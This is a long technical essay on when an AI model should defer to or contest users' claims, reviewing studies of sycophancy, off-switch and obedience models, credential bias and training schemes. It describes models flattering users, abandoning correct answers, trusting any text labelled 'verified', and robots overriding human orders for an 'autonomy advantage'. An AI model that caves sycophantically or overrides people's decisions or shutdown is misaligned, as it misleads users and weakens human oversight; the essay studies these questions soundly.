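Suppose the passenger says they drive this route for a living. The assistant can't check this, but it can estimate how often people who say it are right. If real drivers are right 95% of the time and everyone else 60%, the average accuracy of people making the claim is above 64% as long as more than about 11% of them are telling the truth. If those who make the claim falsely are right only 30% of the time, more than half would have to be honest. The value of a credential therefore depends heavily on how often the people who falsely claim it are right. It would also fall if users learned that claiming to be a driver ended the argument.

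Even a genuine credential covers only certain subjects. Cao and Huang give the example of a computer science PhD student who is a novice in physics. Students in Park and colleagues' study rated themselves differently across subtopics and changed their ratings within a session as they learned more or met something unfamiliar. An assistant should therefore give less weight to evidence from neighbouring subjects. If the three correct claims in the Beta example had been about trains, and the assistant had counted each as a third of a check, the estimate would have been seven out of 11, or 63.6%, just too low to favour 22:40.

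An assistant can often test a user's claim more easily than it can test the user. If the claim is about the 22:40 service, for example, the assistant could ask for a related detail. A driver could say which depot the service leaves from, and any passenger at the stop could read out the line above the 22:40 on the notice.

### When the estimate is unfair

Two passengers might read the same notice and both report 22:40. One writes fluent standard English, and the assistant estimates their reliability at 70%. The other writes in a dialect or a second language, and the assistant estimates theirs at 60%. If the break-even point is 64%, the assistant accepts the first passenger's report and contests the second's, although both have the same evidence.

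The cues that researchers have tested make this a realistic risk. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that differences in language proficiency, personality and how much someone tends to write could be mistaken for differences in knowledge. Park and colleagues warn that typing rhythm varies with fatigue, the keyboard and motor impairments. A user who types slowly because of a tremor could appear less expert on every subject. Typing patterns can also help identify people, which threatens their privacy. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's mistakes to monitor workers. A lasting score of how often each user had been wrong would carry a similar risk.

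Fluent writers might be more accurate on average, so a rule that used fluency might reduce total errors. But an assistant following that rule would still wrongly doubt well-informed people who write haltingly, and they would have to prove themselves again in each new conversation. Developers can measure the problem by giving an assistant the same claim in several dialects and comparing how often it objects. The assistant can also avoid much of the problem by asking both passengers where they learned the time of the last bus. Both would mention the notice, which is much better evidence than their grammar.

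## Where should the user's judgment stand?

Even if an assistant knew exactly how often each user was right, it couldn't use that alone to settle every disagreement. A user who is usually wrong about medicine still knows where they feel pain. For someone choosing between two jobs, the right answer may depend entirely on what they want. And a user is entitled to decide how to spend their own evening, even if they choose badly. The assistant has a different reason to defer in each case, so what it can contest also differs.

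### When the user can see more

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates side information with a person who diagnoses disease from a chest X-ray and also has the patient's medical records, while the AI has only the image. The rejector can't check whether those records contain anything useful.

In a chat, the user can type the facts the assistant is missing, and is often its only source on their symptoms, code base or family. But people tend to mix what they observed with what they concluded. Someone who feels their chest tighten when they climb stairs may report it as a strained muscle, which is a diagnosis. A programmer may know that a function ran twice and be wrong about why. Users' access to the facts is a good reason to defer to their observations, but a much weaker reason to defer to their conclusions.

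Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a bug comes from old data in a program's cache, and the user replies that they checked and the cache is off. If the cache is causing the bug, it must be on, and perhaps 5% of users would mistakenly report that it is off. If the bug is elsewhere, perhaps 60% would report that the cache is off. The formula for combining judgments compares 0.80 × 0.05 with 0.20 × 0.60, so the chance that the cache is to blame falls to 25%. Now suppose the user doubts that the cache is the problem but hasn't checked. If 40% of users would express that doubt when the cache is to blame and 60% when it isn't, the chance falls only to 73%. The user is equally skilled in both cases, but only the observation should make the assistant favor another explanation.

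### Do people add anything the system lacks?

A person can have useful information that an algorithm lacks and still be less accurate than the algorithm. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test for such information separately from accuracy. The test finds pairs of cases with identical inputs to the algorithm, swaps the expert's answers within each pair, and checks whether the expert's score gets worse. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, a swap is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

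They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. By that measure, the doctors were right 55% of the time. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

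The doctors still knew something that the score left out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had no extra information, that split would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. A doctor can ask, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores.

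Two cases rarely match exactly in data like X-rays, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. If an expert's answers still correlate with the truth within such a group, the expert is adding information those models miss. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and the expert is right 70% of the time about both ill and healthy patients. Instead of giving everyone a 50% chance of illness, the system can estimate 70% or 30%, depending on the expert's answer. Its average squared error then falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that the improvement over any model in the class is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's answers and the truth, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. In this example the covariance is 0.1,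 so four times its square is 0.04, which matches the drop from 0.25 to 0.21.

In a test on 500 X-rays, three radiologists and eight leading algorithms looked for collapsed lungs and did about equally well overall. All eight algorithms classified 148 of the patients as ill. The reported rates imply that 106 of these patients were ill and 42 were healthy. One radiologist cleared 18 of the healthy patients but also cleared 17 of the ill ones.

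Accepting that radiologist's answers outright would have given 107 correct diagnoses, compared with the algorithms' 106. The answers were more useful as evidence, since the chance of illness was 72% in the whole group but 49% among patients this radiologist cleared. An assistant may similarly learn from a user's objection without adopting the user's answer. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so the extra information came from reading the same images differently. Access to the patients' records might have added more.

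A developer could run a similar test on an assistant by collecting answers it gave with equal confidence and checking whether it was wrong more often when users objected. The test would require a record of the correct answers, and it would work better for facts than for decisions, because a decision can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to affect how students do. It checks whether those actions are related to students' later outcomes in ways that administrative records can't explain.

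### Questions without a true answer

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-defined loss function and leaves out people who care about several things at once. Many questions that users bring to an assistant involve competing priorities. Suppose that each month one job pays £300 more and another saves 20 hours of commuting. The assistant can work out that the second job is better for anyone who values an hour at more than £15, but not whether this user should value it that highly. Learning to defer needs a true answer to count errors against, and here no answer is true independently of the user's own priorities.

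A developer could use the majority's choice as the label, but the assistant would then learn that people with unusual priorities are unreliable. If 80% of people would take the better-paid of two jobs, a user who preferred the one with more free time would look mistaken, and the assistant would contest that preference as though it were a factual error. Asking users a year later whether they chose well would be better, but they would know how only one of the two jobs turned out.

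*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests 25 models on six behaviours, including whether they respect users' unusual priorities. In this test, simulated users hold a highly unconventional value, such as caring about palindromes, and must choose between it and something like money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the value and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst at respecting unusual priorities.

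The assistant can still contest plenty in such conversations. If someone wants flat 1221 because the number is a palindrome, the assistant can correct them if they have the rent wrong. It can also point out an apparent conflict between their aims, such as saying that saving money matters most and then choosing the most expensive flat. But the user may have changed their mind about saving, or may never have meant it that strictly, so the assistant should ask rather than assume a mistake.

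### Should a machine obey someone who makes mistakes?

If users know their own aims but sometimes choose badly, an assistant that understood those aims could in principle serve them better by ignoring some instructions. Two papers show when this is true.

In the model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Waiting resembles contesting, because the robot shows the person what it would do and leaves the decision with them. The benefit of waiting over the better of the other two options is

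$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose an assistant that manages a user's calendar could move dinner half an hour earlier so that the user can catch the 22:10 bus. There is an 80% chance that the change is worth 10 to the user, and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because a guest can't come earlier. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. Asking a user who always judges correctly is worth 8, because the change goes ahead only when it is good. If the user judges correctly with probability $p$, asking is worth $12p-4$, so the assistant should ask whenever $p$ is above two thirds. If the chance that the change was good were 98%, the assistant should ask only if $p$ was above about 96%.

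Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They then allow for a person who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the benefit of waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

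Here $\pi'(U)$ is how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better to wait when it is unsure and the person's choices depend closely on what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

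The argument doesn't always favour the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it easier to correct but less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible.

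*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's aims from a series of orders. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, though worse mistakes are less likely. The robot estimates the weights from past orders and can then obey the latest order or do something else. Milli and colleagues call its average gain over always obeying the "autonomy advantage".

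"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a user tells an assistant which restaurant to book on 100 occasions and chooses poorly on ten. From the other orders, the assistant learns that the user likes quiet, cheap places. If it corrects eight of the ten poor choices and otherwise obeys, 98 bookings are right instead of 90. When people make more mistakes, the robot can eventually improve more on obedience, but it also takes longer to learn from their orders.

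This result assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose that on 15 of the 100 occasions the user chose a more expensive restaurant because it had step-free access, but the assistant's model covers only price and noise. The assistant would treat those orders as slips and override them. It would still catch the eight real slips, but only 83 bookings would be right, seven fewer than if it had always obeyed. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blind obedience.

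Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's aims is missing something. If a model is rich enough, nearly any single order makes sense under some set of aims. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can make sense of each one separately. If too many orders look senseless, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did little harm when they weren't. An assistant could apply the same reasoning to a user who keeps making choices that seem irrational, since the most likely explanation may be that it has misunderstood what the user wants.

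### What does a right to decide add?

In both models, the only reason to defer is that the person will probably benefit, and it doesn't matter who makes the decision. An assistant confident enough about an adult's interests could therefore treat the adult like the toddler in the car. Milli and colleagues do conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, but their reason is that the robots' models are likely to be wrong. That reason would weaken as those models improved.

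If the user has the right to decide something, such as the time of dinner, the assistant shouldn't override their decision, however confident it is that they would be better off. A fixed penalty for overriding the user wouldn't have the same effect, because a large enough expected benefit would outweigh the penalty. Once overriding is ruled out, the assistant's accuracy matters mainly for deciding whether to object, and the good an objection does depends on whether the user heeds it.

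Objecting can also help people exercise this right. Sturgeon and colleagues treat correcting misinformation as a way to support human agency, because misinformed people may act against their own goals. In their tests of this, a simulated user sends a dense paragraph with one false statement and no request, so the assistant has to point out the error unprompted.

It is less clear what an assistant should do when users try to hand over a decision. In another set of tests, simulated users ask the assistant to make an important life decision for them, say they will act on the answer, and give reasons such as stress. Assistants score better if they leave the decision with the user. But handing over a decision is itself a choice, and people often ask a trusted friend to choose for them. Sturgeon and colleagues defend the test by arguing that current models shouldn't settle consequential matters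 in a single reply. That defence depends on the models' limits and the brevity of the exchange, so it may weaken as assistants improve and learn more about their users.

The user's right to decide covers only their own affairs, and it doesn't entitle them to the assistant's help. An assistant that declines to help with a dangerous plan has not overridden the user, who can still go ahead without its help.

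### What do developers' rules say?

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 follows the same division in its bug-fixing example, where Claude objects and then tries the user's way. Quietly fixing the bug by another method would override the user, even if the program worked better.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The revision also clarifies how GPT should use its judgment in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction and oversight. Honesty is a reason for the model to tell users when they have a fact wrong, and human agency is a reason to leave the decision with them.

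The two companies' rules seem to follow the same basic pattern, in which the assistant objects openly and then respects the user's choice. Anthropic's example is a disagreement over method, where the user may simply prefer a different approach. OpenAI has also addressed requests that rest on a mistake, in an August update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Under earlier guidance, from September 2025, models that can take actions should behave like a consultant working under an agreed scope and act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement. By that rule, the calendar assistant shouldn't move the dinner without permission, even when the off-switch calculation favours acting.

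### A diet plan built on a false belief

Real requests often combine all of these. Suppose a user writes: "I have type 2 diabetes, so I can't eat any fruit. Apples make me bloated anyway. Please plan a week of vegetarian meals with no fruit."

The assistant should accept that apples make this user bloated, because it has no better evidence about their digestion. It also has no reason to contest the wish for vegetarian meals, which is a preference. But the assistant is probably more reliable than the user on whether people with type 2 diabetes can eat whole fruit, and they usually can. A single reliability score for all the user's health claims would make the assistant either too doubtful about the apples or too accepting of the mistake about diabetes.

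Even the false claim may be based on side information. A doctor may have told this user to avoid fruit because of another condition, and the user may have wrongly assumed that the advice applies to everyone with diabetes. The assistant could therefore say that type 2 diabetes doesn't normally rule out fruit and ask whether a doctor advised otherwise. It should do this before presenting the plan, since the user may no longer want a week without fruit.

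If the user still wants a fruit-free meal plan, the assistant should write it, using vegetables to supply the vitamins that fruit would have provided. It shouldn't slip in berries on the theory that the user's real aim is steady blood sugar and that berries are compatible with it. Even if that is right about blood sugar, it may miss something else the user cares about, as with the restaurant user who cared about step-free access. Some people, for example, find it easier to give up a food completely than to measure portions. The assistant also shouldn't introduce the plan by saying that fruit is off limits for diabetics, because it can agree to the menu without endorsing the reason for it.

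The answer changes if the user has type 1 diabetes and wants a diet that will let them stop taking insulin, because acting on the false belief is now likely to kill them. The assistant should say so plainly, urge them to keep taking their insulin and speak to their doctor, and decline to write a plan meant to replace the insulin. It can still help with meals that fit around their treatment.

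## Do current assistants weigh users' claims well?

An assistant that weighed claims well would move further towards a claim from a more reliable source, and less far if it was already sure of its own answer. Suppose an assistant answering a ten-option question gives A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 10%, and then someone says the answer is B. If this person's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, the probability of B should rise to 20% if they are right 20% of the time, to 50% if they are right half the time, and to 90% if they are right 90% of the time. The assistant should keep A if the person is right 20% of the time and switch to B in the other two cases, though only narrowly at 50%. If it had started out 99% sure of A, it should have kept A in all three cases.

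A fair test therefore has to vary the quality of the evidence and see whether the assistant's answers change with it.

### Does the source matter?

Shapira and colleagues ran such a test on four frontier models: GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another language model had rated most plausible. They varied only the source of the claim, which could be the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model had to call.

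Every kind of source led the models to change some answers. They adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user believed it, and least often when it came from an ordinary third party such as a friend. When the source was described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, adoption rose with the stated accuracy. In another test, a professor endorsed one wrong answer and the user another. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the professor more often than with the user, in many cases by a wide margin.

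These results suggest that the changes were in the right direction, but don't show whether they were the right size. The right size depends on how sure each model was beforehand, which the researchers did not measure, and on how common each mistake is. Plausible wrong answers are probably common.

A user's claim that a tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as a real result from the tool. That is reasonable if users report tool results honestly, but a user can make that claim without having used any tool.

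### Is it flattery?

Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false belief changed the models' answers by about the same amount whether the models were told that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, the models were told that only factual correctness counted. A common explanation for sycophancy is that training rewards replies people like, and people like agreement. But if models agree in order to please, they should have agreed less when told that the user would not see the answer.

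The models seemed to understand the difference. They answered questions about who would see the reply, and the researchers added a small game in which one option earned points only if the user received the message. The result makes it unlikely that the models were adjusting their answers to an audience, but it doesn't rule out a habit, learned in training, of agreeing regardless of who would see the reply.

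*BASIL* offers another way to isolate the user's influence. It has a model estimate how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability the model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compares this with the probability the model actually gives. The questions, which have no easy answers, are about how a negotiation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The method then adds a prediction from either a named stranger or the user.

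All six models moved further towards the user's prediction than towards the stranger's. Starting from a probability of 50%, the extra shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 52%, Llama 3.2 3B to 65% and Llama 3.2 1B to 76%. The gap was small in the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more than the stranger, so the gap is good evidence of a bias towards users.

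The models' handling of evidence was a bigger problem. Even before the user gave an opinion, their stated beliefs typically differed from what Bayes' rule implied by 20 to 45 percentage points. The user's opinion then increased or reduced the error, depending on the error's direction. Suppose the evidence justifies 57% and a model says 65%. If the user's agreement pushes it to 75%, the error more than doubles. If the model had said 50%, a push to 57% would have removed the error, but only by luck. *BASIL* also leaves the user's opinion out of the Bayesian calculation, so its error figures don't measure how much weight a well-informed user deserves.

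Some results from smaller models are hard to explain as a response to evidence. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts in which the user only hoped for an answer, such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 57.7% of questions, about as often as when the user stated a belief. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 73.6%, compared with 50.6% for a belief. A wish isn't evidence for an answer, so it should have had no effect.

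### What does a credential do?

Studies have found conflicting effects of claimed expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on four-option questions, with prompts that included a user's belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average when the user gave no level of expertise. Adding one made almost no difference, with agreement averaging 62.8% for self-described beginners and 62.3% for self-described experts.

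The researchers conclude that these models don't represent a user's expertise internally. They base this partly on two models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, which were nearly the same for beginners and experts. But this conclusion fits less well with their results for prompts that attributed the belief to a third person ("they"), where four of the seven models agreed with experts more often than with beginners. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 23.9% of beginners and 35.3% of experts, and Qwen2.5-7B with 23.5% and 34.1%. The other three models showed little change or the reverse.

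The wording of the prompt therefore explains much of the conflict with the results of Shapira and colleagues, whose experts were also third parties. Models seem to respond to the credentials of someone the user quotes, but much less to credentials the user claims. But a plain "I believe" tends to persuade them more than the same belief attributed to someone without credentials.

Kumar and Chopra (2026) found a similar split in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They asked eight models to answer trivia questions in their own words. The prompt then gave a wrong answer, attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of claim added to the rate of wrong answers in five of the models.

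| Model | Verified source | Self-described expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

In the other three models, the two effects were closer together. In seven of the eight models, the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. In the open-weight models, a hedged suggestion was the least persuasive wording and "verified" was the most persuasive, so the models were reacting to the note's wording, not just its presence.

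GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 gave almost no weight to a user's claim of expertise, yet often gave up correct answers because of the label "verified", which was only a word in the prompt that the same user could have typed. An assistant like this would doubt an honest bus driver but believe a dishonest passenger who wrote "according to the verified timetable". Some preference for sources over users is still sensible, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger's claim of expertise.

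### What happens when sycophancy goes down?

A model can look less sycophantic because it has become better at judging claims, or because it ignores more of them. To tell these apart, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, and had the user or a credible source suggest the correct answer. These made up half of the new set; in the other half, the model had initially been right and the suggestion was wrong.

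| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it was also much less willing to accept a credible correction. The quality of the source had less effect on Opus 5, whose adoption rate was 6 points higher for the credible source than for the user, compared with 20 points higher for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything a credible source said, so it can't have used its own knowledge much to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Opus 5 may have been more selective, but the averages don't show whether it accepted mostly correct suggestions.

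Differences between models can have many causes, including how confident each one was initially, so the researchers also varied the instructions given to a single model. One set told it to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to consider whether the user's claim was correct. Another told it not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Neither mentioned any other source, yet both made the models less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools. The researchers also altered activations directly in two open-weight models. The drop in deference to users correlated closely with the drop in deference to other sources, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

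To see whether the two behaviours share machinery inside a model, the researchers removed some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This requires access to the weights, so they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and estimated how much less likely those replies would become if a given weight $w$ were zero. The estimate is

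$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the reply, which is higher when the reply is less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one in ten million.

On new questions, the share of answers that Llama changed under user pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models did about as well as before at reading, recalling facts and writing code. They could also still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use what they were told.

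But they had become harder to correct. The next table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the suggested answer. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

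The treatment reduced Llama's response to users' false claims by 35% and its response to reliable corrections by 53%, so it weakened the useful behaviour more. Qwen did better, with reductions of 42% and 25% respectively.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the weights this selected in Llama, and 30% in Qwen, had also been selected using sycophantic replies. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a search based on recalling facts gave 1% or less. Sycophancy and the handling of claims from reliable sources therefore depend on partly overlapping sets of weights.

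Kumar and Chopra found more separation between deference to sources and deference to users. They measured how a model's average activations changed when a source endorsed an answer, and called this change the source direction. They found a user direction in the same way, then removed each one from the model's activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

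The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were almost parallel, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. They suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, while a small remainder depends on who endorsed it. A general instruction to be less agreeable would probably affect the shared part, whereas their method was designed to isolate the difference. They didn't check whether the models could still benefit from correct sources afterwards, so their method may have the same side effect.

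The studies disagree more sharply about whether models that resist users also resist sources. Shapira and colleagues found that the two went together across their models, but Grok-4.20 resisted users almost completely and still accepted the verified source's claims. Differences in either the models or the prompts could explain the disagreement. Kumar and Chopra used open-ended questions because they thought multiple-choice questions might reveal that the model was being tested, and their user claimed to be an expert. Because each study tested only a handful of models, the correlation within each model is better evidence than the comparison between models.

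Reducing one kind of sycophancy may also leave others unchanged. Shapira and colleagues found that removing the weights had no consistent effect on whether the models overpraised users' work or endorsed their moral views.

### Do good arguments count for more than a confident tone?

The models that Kim and Khashabi tested accepted rebuttals more often when the rebuttals included reasoning. To see whether the quality of the reasoning mattered, the researchers had another language model score both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the tested model's own when the model accepted the rebuttal, and 2.58 points lower when the model rejected it. Quality mattered, but the scores overlapped heavily, so the models often accepted the weaker argument.

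The setting also affected how often models chose the rival answer. In one version of the experiment, a user gave the rebuttal in conversation. In another, the model saw its original answer and the rival answer side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini chose the rival answer more often in conversation, even though the arguments were the same. GPT-4.1, for instance, gave up 23.5% of its correct answers in conversation and 13.4% when comparing the answers side by side.

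The table shows how often the models gave up correct and incorrect answers, and how this would affect their accuracy. The "even split" column assumes that a model was right in half of the disagreements, roughly as in the experiment. The last column assumes that it was right in 80% of them and still switched at the same rates.

| How the rival answer appeared | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Final accuracy, even split | Final accuracy, model right 80% |
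|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, formal wording | 16% | 32% | 58% | 73% |
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Full reasoning, in conversation | 45% | 66% | 61% | 57% |
| "The answer should be…" | 76% | 93% | 59% | 38% |

When half of the models' initial answers were right, all four ways of challenging them raised accuracy from 50% to around 60%. The wording of the challenge affected how often the models switched answers far more than how well they chose when to switch. A model that was usually right would therefore lose accuracy from every kind of challenge, and a user who casually insisted on another answer would cut its accuracy by more than half.

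These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. Still, the side-by-side result suggests a simple precaution for when a user disagrees. Before replying, the assistant could compare the two answers in a separate step that leaves out the rest of the conversation.

### Too deferential, too stubborn or undiscriminating?

How deferential a model looks depends partly on whether researchers count apologies or changed answers. Alnasser and colleagues analysed 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who challenged an answer, usually without new evidence. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, by apologising, praising or expressing agreement, but kept their original claim in 65%. They modified it in another 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in fewer than 2%. More than half of the apologies came with an unchanged answer.

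The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A low rate is reassuring here because a bare "that's completely false" is weak evidence, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether GPT-5.2 would change its mind for a good reason.

The experiments suggest that only some current assistants are too deferential. Small models often are, and may give in even when the user only expresses a wish. Several larger models barely respond to a user's unsupported opinion or claimed expertise but accept almost any claim that sounds official. Opus 5 appears too resistant to both kinds of claim. The most widespread fault is that models distinguish poorly between strong and weak evidence. Their answers do respond to its apparent quality, but wording, labels and the form of the conversation can matter as much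 as the evidence itself.

Making an assistant more or less trusting overall is possible but would not fix this. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define trust in *TRUSTMI* as a willingness to act on a claim that the assistant can't check and that could be false. They used Claude Opus 5 to generate 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, only one of which relied on the user's word. For example, if a user says they have backed up their files, a trusting assistant might explain how to wipe the disk, while a less trusting one might also include a step to check the backup.

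From these pairs, the researchers learned a pattern of changes to apply to a model's activations. Adding the pattern made all six models they tested rely more on users' claims, and subtracting it made them rely less. Larger changes had larger effects, and the effect appeared even when the researchers altered only the activations for the user's message, before the model began to reply. An assistant's reliance on its users can therefore be adjusted, but one setting would apply equally to a passenger who has just read the notice at the stop and to one who half-remembers last year's trip. The experiment did not test whether the models could distinguish more trustworthy claims from less trustworthy ones.

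## Can an assistant be trained to contest only the right claims?

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports experiments in which prompts that told models to be less agreeable also made them less willing to follow credible sources. To avoid this, developers need training examples that reward an assistant for objecting in some cases and deferring in others.

A chat version of a learning-to-defer training record would need the question, the user's claim, any evidence of the user's reliability, the true answer and the reply to reward. Developers would also have to ask the assistant the question without the user's claim first, to find out which of four cases the record belongs to: both are right, both are wrong, only the user is right, or only the assistant is right.

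| Assistant's own answer | User's claim | Evidence about the user | True answer | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 (right) | 22:40 (wrong) | Half-remembers last year's trip | 22:10 | Contest the claim |
| 22:10 (wrong) | 22:40 (right) | Has just read the notice | 22:40 | Accept the claim |
| 22:10 (right) | 22:10 (right) | Half-remembers last year's trip | 22:10 | Confirm the claim |
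| 22:10 (wrong) | 22:40 (wrong) | Mentions a public holiday | 21:30 | Question both times and check the holiday timetable |

Suppose again that the assistant is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the user on 70, with independent errors. Then only the assistant is right on 24 questions, only the user on 14, both on 56 and neither on 6. If the developer trains only on the 30 questions that the user got wrong, an assistant that disputes every claim gets a perfect training score. In use, it would also dispute the user's 70 correct claims.

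Training on user approval discourages the assistant from contesting claims. If users approve of 90% of the replies that agree with them and 50% of those that don't, the assistant gets the most approval by always agreeing. The final score would then be 70, the same as the user's alone and ten lower than the assistant's alone.

If the training data has as many disagreements in which the assistant is right as ones in which the user is right, always objecting and always giving way each score 50%, so the assistant has to learn to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart to score higher. But this even mix would also teach it to trust users a little too much, because in this example it is right in 24 disagreements for every 14 in which the user is right. Developers would need to correct for the real proportions.

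Rewarding the assistant for matching the true answer will sometimes reward a bad decision, such as deferring to a user who only half-remembers a trip but happens to be right. These cases do little harm over many records. If such users are right in 35% of disagreements, objecting to them still earns the reward 65% of the time. The assistant can learn this only if the records show what kind of user made each claim, and most existing training sets leave that out.

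### Training on both kinds of disagreement

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models argue about trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points earned by all the replies that followed from it. The researchers used the scores for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to give the better one.

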